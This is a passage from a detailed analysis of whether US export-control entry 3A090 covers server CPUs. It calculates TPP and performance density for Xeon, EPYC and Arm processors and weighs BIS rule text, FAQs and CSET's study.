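BIS counts "all die area", so an exporter can't deduct the parts of a compute die that do no matrix arithmetic. The article *Granite Rapids* lists cores, cache and memory controllers on each compute die, and TechPowerUp puts the shared cache at 168 megabytes per die.

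Disabled cores also count toward die area. When Intel launched the 128-core model, it would not say how many cores each of the three tiles has. Because 128 doesn't divide evenly by three, SemiAccurate concluded that each tile must have at least 43, for a total of at least 129, with at least one unused. A disabled core adds area but no TPP, so a model with fewer working cores on the same dies has a lower performance density at the same clock speed.

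**I/O dies** hold the links to other processors and devices, and have no CPU cores. Including their area is the better reading. When BIS defines advanced-node integrated circuits, it divides them into logic and two types of memory, NAND flash and DRAM. An I/O die is plainly not memory, and much of it is digital control circuitry. The purpose of performance density might favour leaving out silicon that adds nothing to AI performance, since including it makes a chip look less dense, but the definition makes no exception for such silicon.

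By the same reasoning, the die area of a 192-core EPYC 9005 would include all thirteen dies, because its I/O die is also made on a FinFET process. The total does not affect that processor's classification, because its TPP is below 1600.

**Bridges and interposers.** Intel connects the 6980P's dies with small silicon bridges embedded in the package substrate. Another common method places all the dies on an interposer, a larger sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Neither counts toward die area if it contains only wiring, even if a factory makes the interposer on a FinFET production line, because a part must be a logic die to count. If wiring-only parts counted, two processors with identical compute dies could have different performance densities because of their packaging.

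**Stacked dies.** In some of its processors, AMD bonds an extra cache die to a compute die. An exporter could call the cache die memory because it stores data. But cache normally uses static memory cells, and BIS's definition of advanced-node memory covers only NAND and DRAM. The same cache would also count if AMD built it into the compute die. These points favour counting the cache die's area, but they don't settle the matter.

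If a stacked die counts, its whole area should count, even though it takes up no extra space on the package. BIS explicitly uses the footprint when it calculates memory density for DRAM stacks, but it includes "all die area" for logic. A base die that contains working logic should therefore add its full area to the area of the dies on top of it. Blank silicon that only supports a stack or spreads heat would add nothing.

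**On-package memory.** Intel has sold Xeons with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM dies to move data faster. The DRAM doesn't count toward the area because it isn't logic. BIS controls some HBM separately under 3A090.c, but not when it shares a package with logic and the package's main function is processing. An HBM stack may have a control die at the bottom. If that die was made with a non-planar process, an exporter could reasonably argue for adding its area, but BIS's notes don't cover this case.

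### The density of the Xeon 6980P

Unofficial estimates put the 6980P's compute dies at about 598 square millimetres each and its I/O dies at about 241:

3 × 598 + 2 × 241 = 1,794 + 482 = 2,276 square millimetres

At the base-clock TPP, its density is 4,194 ÷ 2,276 = 1.84. Leaving out the I/O dies raises it to 4,194 ÷ 1,794 = 2.34. Both results are between 1.6 and 5.92, so the processor is in the lower tier.

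The choice of clock speed has a much larger effect:

| Clock | GHz | TPP | Density, all five dies | Density, compute dies only | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMX base (estimate) | 1.1 | 2,307 | 1.01 | 1.29 | Outside 3A090 |
| Base | 2.0 | 4,194 | 1.84 | 2.34 | Lower tier |
| All-core limit under AMX (estimate) | 2.13 | 4,474 | 1.97 | 2.49 | Lower tier |
| All-core boost | 3.2 | 6,711 | 2.95 | 3.74 | Upper tier |

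If all five dies count, the 6980P needs a TPP of about 3,642 (1.6 × 2,276 mm² of die area) to enter the lower tier, which it reaches at 1.74 GHz. If only the compute dies count, it needs about 2,870, which it reaches at 1.37 GHz. Whether the I/O dies count therefore affects the classification only between those two speeds, and none of the clocks in the table falls in that range.

### Why a large CPU reaches 4800 first

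The 6980P cannot realistically enter the upper tier through performance density. With 2,276 square millimetres of die area, it would need a TPP of about 13,474 and a clock speed of 6.4 GHz to reach a density of 5.92. It would pass the 4800 TPP threshold at a much lower clock speed.

A processor with more than about 811 square millimetres of applicable die area always reaches a TPP of 4800 before it reaches a performance density of 5.92, because 811 × 5.92 is roughly 4800. Two of the 6980P's compute dies together are well over that size.

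Adding cores raises a processor's TPP but not its performance density if the die area grows in proportion. The 6980P has about 17.8 square millimetres of silicon per working core, including each core's share of the cache and I/O dies. Each core adds 16.384 TPP per gigahertz, so the chip's performance density is about 0.92 per gigahertz of clock speed.

To reach a performance density of 5.92 at 3 GHz, a processor with the 6980P's AMX rate could have no more than 8.3 square millimetres of die area per core, less than half the 6980P's figure. A smaller CPU might manage this if its designer used a denser process and left out much of the cache. Sixty-four AMX cores at 3 GHz have a TPP of 3,146, so the whole processor, including I/O, would have to fit within 531 square millimetres.

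A CPU with more than 3,000 square millimetres of die area cannot fall in the lower tier of 3A090, because its performance density is below 1.6 at any TPP under 4800. It is outside 3A090 unless its TPP is at least 4800, which puts it in the upper tier.

Intel's next generation will make the area harder to calculate. HotHardware's *Intel Diamond Rapids Packs 256 Cores, 16 Core Chiplets* reports that the largest model has 22 pieces of silicon, including sixteen core dies, and 1.28 gigabytes of last-level cache. To calculate its area, an exporter would have to consider the six other pieces separately. That may not be necessary for the 256-core version, because it would reach a TPP of 4800 at only 1.14 GHz if AMX keeps its current rate. Area is more likely to matter for models with fewer cores.

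### How reliable are published die sizes?

Vendors publish core counts and clock speeds, but die sizes often come from leaks or from people who open a package and measure the dies. CSET could not find the die area of some chips it analysed, so it could not calculate their performance density. The missing die areas matter only for chips with a TPP between 1600 and 4800.

Reported die sizes can disagree. Wccftech's *Intel Nova Lake Tile Die Size Is Reportedly Under 100 mm2* covers a leak about a forthcoming desktop processor and puts its standard compute tile at under 100 square millimetres. Wccftech's *Intel Nova Lake Compute Tile Die Sizes Revealed* puts the same tile at about 110. The reports are closer on the version with 144 megabytes of extra cache, at about 154 and 150 square millimetres respectively. The extra cache would therefore take up roughly 40 to 56 square millimetres without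 raising the processor's TPP.

An error of that size would not change the 6980P's position at its base clock. Its density would fall below 1.6 only if its applicable area exceeded 2,621 square millimetres, 15% more than the estimate. It would enter the upper tier through density only if the area were less than about 708 square millimetres, barely larger than one of its compute dies. A 10% error could change the result for a processor close to a boundary. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 3,642 for an area of 2,276 square millimetres, and at about 4,006 if the area is 10% larger.

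A smaller uncertainty is how to measure each die. Manufacturers cut dies from a wafer along narrow strips of unused silicon, and part of each strip can remain around the die's edge. BIS specifies square millimetres but not whether to include this border. A border 0.1 millimetres wide on every side would add about 1.6% to the area of a square die of 598 square millimetres.

An exporter should get the area from the chip's designer rather than rely on a published estimate, especially because License Exception NAC requires a stated density. Foundries should have the figure too. BIS estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre.

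## Where the top server CPUs fall

Among US server CPUs, only Intel's AMX processors reach the thresholds at advertised all-core clock speeds. The table lists the leading models' scores and the tier each would fall into if 3A090 covers CPUs. Most are the top models in their families by core count or specified performance. The Xeon 6776P, a smaller current model, is almost exactly on a threshold.

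Where a cell has two figures, the left one is for the base clock and the right one for the all-core boost.

| Processor | Cores | Clock (GHz) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Tier if CPUs are covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8490H | 60 | 1.9 / 2.9 (see below) | 1,868 / 2,851 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Outside / lower if area is at most 1,782 mm² |
| Xeon 8592+ | 64 | 1.9 / 2.9 | 1,992 / 3,041 | 1,526 | 1.31 / 1.99 | Outside / lower |
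| Xeon 6776P | 64 | 2.3 / 3.6 | 2,412 / 3,775 | 1,678 | 1.44 / 2.25 | Outside / lower |
| Xeon 6980P | 128 | 2.0 / 3.2 | 4,194 / 6,711 | 2,276 | 1.84 / 2.95 | Lower / upper |
| EPYC 9965 | 192 | 2.25 / 3.35 | 885 / 1,317 | Not needed | Not needed | Outside / outside |
| EPYC 9996 | 256 | 2.55 / 4.1 (maximum) | 1,337 / 2,150 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Outside / outside unless area is at most 672 mm² |
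| NVIDIA Grace | 72 | Any | 147 per GHz | Not needed | Not needed | Outside below 10.9 GHz |
| NVIDIA Vera | 88 | Any | 270 per GHz | Not needed | Not needed | Outside below 5.9 GHz |

The Xeon areas are unofficial estimates, and the Xeon scores use the AMX rate alone.

### The Xeon Platinum 8592+

The 8592+ shows how much the choice of clock matters. Supermicro lists it with 64 cores, a base clock of 1.9 GHz and an all-core boost of 2.9 GHz, and TechPowerUp gives the same boost figure. The hardware comparison site Technical City, on its page *Xeon Platinum 8592+*, lists two dies of 763 square millimetres each, or 1,526 in total. Sistla says in the Intel presentation *Diamond Rapids* that this generation still divided the processor into tiles, and that Intel only began splitting it by function with Xeon 6. The 8592+ therefore has no separate I/O die, and both dies should count in full.

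At the base clock:

TPP = 64 × 1.9 × 16.384 = 1,992

Performance density = 1,992 ÷ 1,526 = 1.31

A chip with that TPP needs a density of 3.2 to enter the lower tier, so the 8592+ is well outside 3A090. At the all-core boost:

TPP = 64 × 2.9 × 16.384 = 3,041

Performance density = 3,041 ÷ 1,526 = 1.99

Above a TPP of 2400, a density of 1.6 is enough to put the same chip in the lower tier. The chip meets both thresholds at about 2.33 GHz. It passes 2400 at 2.29 GHz, but its density is then only 1.57.

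The die area estimate comes from a weak source, but an error in it is unlikely to change the 8592+'s classification. At its all-core boost clock, the chip is in the lower tier unless its dies total more than about 1,900 square millimetres, a quarter more than the estimate. At its base clock, it would enter that tier only if the total were below 623 square millimetres.

The clock speed under AMX is a much bigger uncertainty. To stay in the lower tier, the 8592+ has to hold about 80% of its all-core boost while every matrix engine is busy. The workstation Xeon 698X loses a third of its many-core boost in that state. If the 8592+ did the same, it would run at 1.93 GHz and score 2,027, which is outside 3A090. The two chips are from different generations, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it casts doubt on the 3,041 score.

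TechPowerUp also lists a setting in which 20 cores have a guaranteed 2.1 GHz and the other 44 drop to 1.7 GHz. The combined clock speed is lower than that of 64 cores at 1.9 GHz, so this setting doesn't raise the score. The chip can't reach the upper tier on any reading of the rule, because even with all 64 cores at the single-core maximum of 3.9 GHz, the TPP would be 4,089.

### Other Xeons with AMX

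The 8490H is the 60-core top model of the fourth generation. HPE lists it at 1.9 GHz, but the table uses 2.9 GHz, the all-core boost of the later 60-core 8580, as a stand-in. The 8490H would pass a TPP of 2400 at 2.44 GHz, so a somewhat lower boost would not change the result. A larger die area could, because at a TPP of 2,851 the density falls below 1.6 once the dies total more than 1,782 square millimetres, only 17% more than the estimate for the 8592+.

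The 6776P is a harder case, because its classification at the base clock depends on whether I/O dies count. Supermicro lists it with 336 megabytes of cache, which matches two Granite Rapids compute dies at 168 megabytes each. Two compute dies and two I/O dies come to about 1,678 square millimetres. The base-clock TPP of 2,412 is just over the 2400 threshold, so the 6776P needs a density of only 1.6:

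- with all four dies, the density is 1.44 and the processor is outside 3A090;
- with the compute dies alone, it is 2.02 and the processor is in the lower tier.

Counting the I/O dies is the better reading, so the 6776P probably falls outside the thresholds at that clock, but only by a thin margin. The chip also supports Priority Core Turbo, and Supermicro lists 4.6 GHz for eight cores in that mode. With the other 56 cores at base clock, the TPP would be 2,713 and the density 1.62. That density is 0.02 above the threshold, a difference too small to rely on when the die sizes are unofficial.

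The 6980P is the only processor in the table that can reach the upper tier, but two other models in its series can too. Supermicro lists all-core boosts of 3.2 GHz for the 120-core 6979P and 3.5 GHz for the 96-core 6972P, which give TPPs of 6,291 and 5,505. At base clocks, their TPPs are 4,129 and 3,775. Both have too much cache for two compute dies, so they presumably use the same three as the 6980P. If so, their densities at base clocks are 1.81 and 1.66, which put both in the lower tier.

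Diamond Rapids is not yet for sale. Roach (2026) reported in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* that the processor appeared at two partners' booths at a supercomputing conference in November, one of which had a running server.

Its area will probably matter only for versions with fewer than 256 cores. Sistla describes four base tiles that sit under the core dies and hold the shared cache, plus two hub tiles for memory and I/O. According to Rißka's *Intel Diamond Rapids*, the base tiles are made on Intel 3-T, a version of the FinFET process that Intel uses for the 6980P's compute dies. The area of the base tiles should therefore count along with that of the core dies stacked on them, which would lower the density of any model that stays below 4800.

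### AMD and Arm processors

The EPYC 9965 has three times as many cores as the 8592+ but less than half the TPP at either clock. AMD lists a base clock of 2.25 GHz, an all-core boost of 3.35 GHz and a maximum boost of 3.7 GHz. Even with every core at the maximum:

TPP = 192 × 3.7 × 2.048 = 1,455

That is 9% below the lowest threshold, so the 9965 falls outside 3A090 regardless of which clock is used or how large its thirteen dies are.

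Its successor, the EPYC 9996, comes closer. AMD lists it with 256 cores, a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a maximum of 4.1 GHz. If each core has two 512-bit vector units, the chip would reach a total processing performance of 1600 at 3.05 GHz. It would need 4.58 GHz to reach 2400, which is above its maximum clock.

At 4.1 GHz on every core, the 9996 would be in the lower tier only if its applicable area were 672 square millimetres or less. That area would have to hold 256 cores, a gigabyte of L3 cache and, on the better reading, the I/O. AMD uses a newer process, but the 9996 is still very unlikely to be that small, because the 8592+ has more than twice that area with a quarter as many cores.

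This assumes that the 9996's Zen 6 cores do as much vector arithmetic per cycle as Zen 5 cores. If AMD had doubled the rate, the base-clock TPP would be 2,674, and the processor would fall in the lower tier with any area up to about 1,671 square millimetres. AMD (2026) lists AVX-512 among the 9006 series' features but describes support for ACE, the planned x86 matrix instructions, as a future feature, so there is no matrix engine to add to the score yet.

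None of the main US vendors' Arm processors has a matrix engine either. AMD says NVIDIA's Vera has 88 cores. With six vector pipes per core, its TPP is about 270 per gigahertz, so it would have to run at 5.9 GHz to reach 1600. A single Grace processor would need 10.9 GHz.

Graviton5 and the Arm AGI CPU both use the Neoverse V3 core, whose peak rate per gigahertz is at most that of Zen 5. At 3.7 GHz, such a chip would need 212 cores to reach 1600. The Arm processor that does exceed the thresholds is China's LX2, with an INT8 score of about 7,680, but US exporters don't sell it.

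### CSET's count

The main outside attempt to find controlled CPUs is a CSET analysis by Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Brian Love, which Export Compliance Daily covered in *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (August 2024). They examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs, and focused on those with a TPP of at least 1600. For each product, they used data sheets and news articles to check the TPP, the performance density and whether the vendor designed or marketed it for data centres.

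CSET found thirteen Xeons that appeared to be in the lower tier. Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor appeared to need a full licence for China. CSET worded these results cautiously and warned readers not to use its list as a compliance tool.

The Xeon result depends on their preference for the all-core boost clock. Applying that method to Supermicro's list of fifth-generation Xeons puts nine models above 2400:

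| Model | Cores | TPP at base | TPP at all-core boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8593Q | 64 | 2,307 | 3,146 |
| 8592+ | 64 | 1,992 | 3,041 |
| 8592V | 64 | 2,097 | 3,041 |
| 8580 | 60 | 1,966 | 2,851 |
| 8570 | 56 | 1,927 | 2,753 |
| 8581V | 60 | 1,966 | 2,556 |
| 8568Y+ | 48 | 1,809 | 2,517 |
| 8558P | 48 | 2,123 | 2,517 |
| 8571N | 52 | 2,045 | 2,471 |

If all nine have the same two dies as the 8592+, each has a density of at least 1.6 at its all-core boost and falls in the lower tier. The other four of CSET's thirteen would then be from the fourth generation, the only other generation in its study with AMX. The 48-core 8558 falls just short of the lower tier, with a TPP of 2,359 at 3.0 GHz. It would pass 2,400 at 3.06 GHz, but would need 3.11 GHz to reach a density of 1.6 as well.

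At base clocks, none of these nine models reaches 2,400, and with two dies each, all are too large to fall into the lower tier. If AMX work slowed them by a third from their all-core boost, the highest score would be about 2,097, and again none would be in the lower tier. Thirteen is therefore a reasonable count by CSET's method, but an exporter who knows Intel's AMX clock limits might get a much smaller one.

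CSET describes its method for third- to fifth-generation Xeons but doesn't mention Xeon 6, because Intel launched the 6980P in September 2024, a month after the study. The same method would put the 6980P, 6979P and 6972P in the upper tier, where CSET had found no Xeons. CSET expected more CPUs to cross the thresholds as vendors improved matrix performance, and these three did so almost immediately.

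Prodigy and the D1 are less useful guides to the server market. Tachyum designed its own instruction set for Prodigy and put a large matrix processor in every core. CSET calculated Prodigy's scores from the operations per second that Tachyum claimed for the new design. CSET cited Prodigy among the products reaching volume production in 2024, but it is unclear whether Tachyum ever shipped it to customers.

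Tesla developed the D1 to train its own AI models, so it is closer to an accelerator than to a processor for databases and websites. Tesla gave the chip's peak as 362 trillion BF16 operations per second, which is a TPP of 5,792. Apart from Prodigy and the D1, all the controlled CPUs on CSET's list are Xeons.

### Workstation Xeons

Intel sells workstation processors that closely resemble some of its server parts. The 64-core Xeon 696X has 336 megabytes of cache and a 350-watt power rating, the same as the 6776P server chip. The 696X has a slightly higher base clock, 2.4 GHz instead of 2.3 GHz, so its TPP is 2,517 instead of 2,412. If the rule were based only on the silicon, the workstation chip would be controlled at least as tightly as the server chip.

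The exclusion for chips outside data centres, which applies below a TPP of 4,800, reverses that. The 86-core 698X is a clearer example. It has a TPP of 4,227 at its ordinary many-core boost of 3.0 GHz, and its cache suggests that it has the same two compute dies as the 6776P, which would give it a density of about 2.5. A server processor with those figures would be in the lower tier. The 6776P does not qualify for the exclusion, even though its TPP is only 3,775 at its all-core boost, because Intel designed it for servers.

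The 698X could conceivably reach the exclusion's limit of 4800. Its 86 cores would pass that limit at 3.41 GHz, which is above its many-core boost but well below its single-core maximum of 4.8 GHz. An exporter who used that maximum for all 86 cores would get 6763, lose the exclusion and have to treat a workstation chip as an upper-tier one. This is another reason to doubt that the single-core maximum is the right clock.

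Marketing could also make the exclusion harder to rely on. Colfax International, a reseller, calls these workstation chips server processors in the heading of its page *Intel Xeon 600 Series Server Processor Specifications*, and promotes them for AI and high-performance computing. A reseller's heading is probably weak evidence against Intel's own positioning, but a company relying on the exclusion would still do well to get such pages corrected.

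### Beside an AI accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 accelerator performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit floating-point operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to match one B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 1 |
| Xeon 6980P at all-core boost | 6,711 | 5.4 |
| Xeon 8592+ at all-core boost | 3,041 | 11.8 |
| EPYC 9965 at all-core boost | 1,317 | 27.3 |

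The difference in performance density is larger. Nvidia's B200 has two dies, and chipmaking equipment can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the total die area is at most about 1,716 square millimetres. The B200's performance density is therefore at least about 21, compared with 2.95 for the 6980P.

The upper tier thus covers a very wide range, and the 6980P would be near the bottom. BIS's November 2026 rule begins to restrict overseas data centres serving Chinese companies at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. If CPUs are covered, about 1,790 6980P processors at the all-core boost would reach that total, which is roughly 900 two-processor servers. About 330 B200s would reach the same total.

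TPP also exaggerates the gap between CPUs with and without a matrix engine. At all-core boost, the 6980P's TPP is 5.1 times that of the EPYC 9965. Intel compared servers with two of each on AI inference and reported much smaller leads. With 8-bit models, the Xeons were up to 1.93 times as fast on a recommendation model, 1.79 times on the image classifier ResNet-50 and 1.18 times on the image generator Stable Diffusion. On four language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters in BF16, they were 1.20 to 1.38 times as fast.

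Intel had an incentive to choose tests that favoured its own processor, so the real advantage may be even smaller. For the language models, it took the EPYC results from AMD's published figures instead of running the tests itself. In the 8-bit tests, which Intel ran on both machines, the Xeons' memory made 8,800 million transfers per second and the EPYCs' made 6,000 million. Some of the Xeons' lead probably came from this faster memory, which doesn't affect TPP.

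## Whether the rule covers general-purpose CPUs

The Xeon 6980P's score of 6,711 puts it in the upper tier only if 3A090 applies to CPUs, and BIS does not appear to have said publicly whether it does. The wording of the entry supports arguments on both sides, but on balance it favours covering CPUs.

### Two lists of chips

Both tiers of 3A090 cover integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units". BIS does not define that term there, but a CPU is an obvious example. If the entry ended with its numerical tests, few people would doubt that it covers a fast enough server CPU.

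The doubt comes from a note that lists types of chip. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security published one such list for 3A090 and another for 3A991.p, the companion entry for less powerful chips. The two lists are nearly identical:

| Type of chip | Named under 3A090 | Named under 3A991.p |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | No | Yes, first |
| GPUs, tensor processors, neural processors | Yes | Yes |
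| In-memory, vision and text processors | Yes | Yes |
| Co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices | Yes | Yes |
| Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) | Yes | No |

The two lists share so much wording that BIS probably drafted one from the other. Someone very likely noticed that the 3A090 version left out CPUs.

The introductory words differ too. BIS wrote that chips under 3A090 "include" the listed types, but that 3A991.p "includes but is not limited to" its listed types. An exporter could argue that BIS would have used the longer wording in 3A090 if it had meant that list to be incomplete too.

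### How much the omission proves

Leaving CPUs out of the examples in 3A090 is not the same as excluding them, since the word "include" normally introduces examples. BIS used much plainer language when it wanted to remove something from 3A090, and it wrote no such exclusion for CPUs. For instance, the entry "does not apply" to non-data-centre chips with a TPP below 4800, and the later control on high-bandwidth memory "does not cover" certain memory packaged with logic.

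The CPU's place on the 3A991.p list is also weaker evidence that 3A090 excludes CPUs than it appears, because nine other chip types are on both lists. 3A991.p covers chips not elsewhere specified ("n.e.s.") that have a processing performance of at least 8 trillion operations per second or fast enough data connections. A GPU can meet that description and still belong in 3A090 if its score is high enough, and the same could be true of a CPU. AMD's EPYC 9965 performs about 111 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its base clock, which is far above the 3A991.p threshold but below those of 3A090.

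The same entry also has an older paragraph for CPUs, 3A991.a, which covers microprocessors that perform at least 5 billion floating-point operations per second (5 GFLOPS) and have a 32-bit or wider arithmetic unit. It doesn't exclude chips specified elsewhere, so an exporter might argue that a specific entry for microprocessors should prevail over a general one for integrated circuits. For computers that meet both the APP limit and the newer thresholds, however, BIS wrote the 2022 rule so that the new controls still apply.

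In 2023, BIS implemented that policy by adding paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine existing entries. One of them, 3A001.z, covers any product in 3A001 that meets "the performance parameters in 3A090", whatever type of chip it is. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) explains that the .z paragraphs preserve a product's original licence requirements alongside the new ones. BIS probably didn't add one to 3A991 because there was little to preserve: the entry itself has only anti-terrorism controls, which 3A090 also has. The omission is weak evidence that BIS expected microprocessors in 3A991 to stay below the thresholds, since GPUs listed under 3A991.p have no .z paragraph there either.

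Wording that the Bureau of Industry and Security used when it restated 3A090 in January 2025 seems to support excluding CPUs. A note there mentions chips "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3", and Note 3 is the list of chip types. A list of examples can't exclude anything, so the phrase makes sense only if the list is complete and chips missing from it are outside the entry. On that reading, CPUs would be outside both 3A090 and the .z paragraphs.

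However, the phrase is probably a mistake. The October 2023 version already contained it with the same numbers, but at that time the list was Note 1, and Note 3 was the note that contained the phrase. BIS seems to have copied a faulty cross-reference that later happened to match the list.

Other errors in the January 2025 text make this more plausible. In the licence table, BIS wrote that the worldwide requirement applied to the whole entry "except 3A090.a", when it should have applied to 3A090.a. It corrected this in the Federal Register (2025) the following month. In a paragraph on foundries, BIS wrote "below" a transistor limit, though its own explanation shows it meant "above". An exporter who used the reference to Note 3 would be relying on one of the least carefully edited parts of the rule.

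### Purpose and timing

BIS widened the thresholds in 2023 with AI training in mind, which suggests leaving out CPUs, since they mostly run finished models. But BIS also mentioned China's deployment of AI models, which includes running finished ones, and supercomputers for designing weapons. The concern about supercomputers can apply to CPUs too, because China's LineShine supercomputer relies on CPUs alone.

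BIS may have left CPUs off the list simply because of timing. It first published the list in October 2022, about three months before Intel launched the first Xeons with AMX. Without AMX, no Xeon came close to the threshold, so BIS had little reason to consider CPUs. When BIS widened the entry a year later, AMX Xeons were on sale, but it still did not add CPUs to the list or explicitly exclude them.

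CSET thinks BIS probably did not intend to control CPUs, but it reads the text as covering them. Another explanation it considers is that BIS did not expect CPUs to reach the threshold for some years.

If BIS deliberately left CPUs out, an exporter can at least argue that BIS intended to exempt them. But if BIS merely failed to foresee how fast CPUs would become, it never decided to exempt them, and the entry's general wording applies to them as it would to any other new chip.

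### What BIS has published

BIS does not appear to have said in any rule, FAQ, comment response or published advisory opinion up to December 2026 whether 3A090 covers CPUs. Several of its documents discuss closely related subjects.

In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to 43 public comments, which it grouped into 78 topics. None of the six topics under 3A090 concerns CPUs, but one response on 4A090, the computer entry, mentions them. BIS noted that exporters must already calculate the adjusted peak performance (APP) of a computer's CPU to classify the computer under an older entry, and wrote that they must "apply the same analysis to 4A090".

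BIS was probably explaining a general method here, in which a computer's classification depends on a chip inside it. The commenter had complained about that method in 4A090 and had not asked which chips count. Someone could still read BIS's statement as an instruction to calculate the CPU's TPP.

In its next response, BIS confirmed that a product must be a general-purpose computer to fall under 4A090. It gave network security appliances and DNA sequencers as examples of products it classifies elsewhere. That requirement for computers makes it harder to argue that CPUs are exempt because they are general-purpose. BIS also gave CPU makers no assurance like the one it gave about telecommunications equipment.

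BIS missed a chance to address CPUs when it simplified the text of 3A090 instead of publishing a calculation guide. Its 2006 guide to APP worked through example calculations for named CPUs, so a guide to TPP might well have included a Xeon.

Most of the FAQs are about other matters, but one answer in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) could affect processors with built-in encryption, which may fall under the encryption entry 5A992. BIS explained that products in that entry are subject to the 3A090 licence requirements if they meet the 3A090 parameters. It kept the answer in its updated *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). A vendor therefore can't avoid the chip controls just by classifying a CPU as an encryption product, although the answer doesn't mention CPUs.

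In its December 2023 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered questions about chiplets and stacked dies, both of which are common in server CPUs. It said exporters should include the static memory on a logic die in that die's area and count every level when logic dies are stacked. This supports counting both the base tiles of Intel's Diamond Rapids and the core dies above them. BIS again did not say whether a CPU could be subject to the calculation.

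In the same FAQs, BIS declines a request to publish a list of chips eligible for License Exception NAC, the notification route for lower-tier chips, because it also considers the end user, end use and volume of each shipment. Such a list would have been the easiest way to find out whether BIS regards any Xeon as a 3A090 chip.

More recent guidance doesn't settle whether the rule covers general-purpose CPUs either. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced computing items to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. Both that reminder and the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published the next month, identify those items by classification number, so an exporter has to know whether a CPU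 is in 3A090 before using either document.

BIS may have answered this question privately, since Intel could have requested an official classification for every Xeon it sells. In the 2023 rule, BIS told a commenter who wanted more licensing data that the law requires it to withhold certain information unless releasing it is in the national interest. The lack of a public ruling is therefore weak evidence that BIS has no position.

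### Earlier controls on processors

US regulators limited CPU exports by performance, then measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), long before they wrote rules for AI chips. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, raised the licence-exception level for general-purpose microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS. President Bush had announced the change that January, and the bureau expected it to reduce licence applications.

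Taken literally, 12,000 MTOPS is 0.012 trillion operations per second, but the MTOPS formula weighted operations differently from TPP, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, when faster CPUs were outgrowing the MTOPS control in 2002, regulators published a higher limit and named the product it applied to.

In 2006 BIS switched to APP, which adds up the performance of a computer's processors. A commenter on the 2022 chip rule gave the APP control level for computers as 29 weighted teraflops, soon to rise to 70. AMD lists an APP of 5.391 for the EPYC 9965, so a computer would need six of these CPUs to exceed the lower level and thirteen to exceed the higher one. A typical server with two of them is well below both levels, even though each CPU has 192 cores.

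Section 744.17 of the export regulations separately covers military use. It requires licences for certain exports of general-purpose microprocessors with a speed of 5 GFLOPS or more and an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* gives examples, including processors for cruise missiles, targeting radar and military reconnaissance drones.

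Every current server CPU far exceeds that speed. A single core of the EPYC 9965 can perform 72 billion 64-bit floating-point operations per second at its base clock, more than fourteen times the limit. Performance therefore no longer distinguishes between current server CPUs under section 744.17, and in practice the restriction depends on who the buyer is and what the processor will be used for.

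This history gives some support to the case against coverage, because regulators usually named general-purpose microprocessors when they wanted to limit them, and they did not name them in 3A090. It also shows that CPUs have never had a general exemption from performance controls. If 3A090 does not cover them, section 744.17 still restricts their sale for military use, but a Chinese cloud company buying CPUs for civilian AI services would face much lighter rules.

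### The presumption for advanced logic chips

BIS's January 2025 presumption puts chips exported by foundries and packaging companies in the upper tier until the exporter shows otherwise. It covers all logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which includes modern server CPUs and many chips with no connection to AI. The presumption doesn't apply to other exporters, so a distributor shipping boxed Xeons doesn't have to rebut it but must still classify the chips correctly.

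The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts two kinds of evidence. One is a data sheet or other statement from an approved or authorised designer, giving the chip's TPP and performance density and indicating that it isn't in 3A090.a. The other is an estimate of the number of transistors in the finished package, which must come from an approved packaging company or from the foundry, if the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other restricted destinations.

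For most server CPUs, the designer's statement is enough. AMD, as an approved designer, could state that the EPYC 9965 is below every threshold. Intel's statement for the Xeon 8592+ would also be enough, even if performance is calculated at the all-core boost clock, because that chip could reach only the lower tier and the presumption concerns the upper one. The exporter would then have to address 3A090.b separately.

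The presumption is harder to rebut for the 6980P because the chip's TPP at its all-core boost clock would confirm it. Intel would have to justify using a lower clock speed, such as the limit under AMX, or persuade BIS that 3A090 does not cover CPUs.

A processor of that size would have too many transistors to stay under the basic limit, which is 30 billion for the whole package. A foundry can estimate the count from die area and the transistor density of its process. The 6980P has about 2,276 square millimetres of silicon, so it would stay under the limit only if its dies averaged less than 13.2 million transistors per square millimetre, far below what modern processes offer. At slightly more than 50 million per square millimetre, one of its 598-square-millimetre compute dies would exceed the limit alone.

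In borderline cases, BIS allows foundries to make a closer estimate from the design file, because the simple method can greatly overstate the transistor count. BIS also raises the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but gives no higher figure for 2028. Most CPUs qualify for these higher limits, but to stay within even the 40 billion limit, the 6980P's dies could average only 17.6 million transistors per square millimetre.

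The presumption is also some evidence that 3A090 has no exemption for CPUs. A foundry can rebut it with performance figures or a transistor count, but not by showing that the chip is a CPU. CPUs are among the largest logic chips that foundries make, so this would have been a natural place to mention an exemption if BIS thought one existed. But BIS was worried about customers who misdescribe their designs, and may have wanted evidence that is harder to fake than a product label.

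### The earlier warning sign

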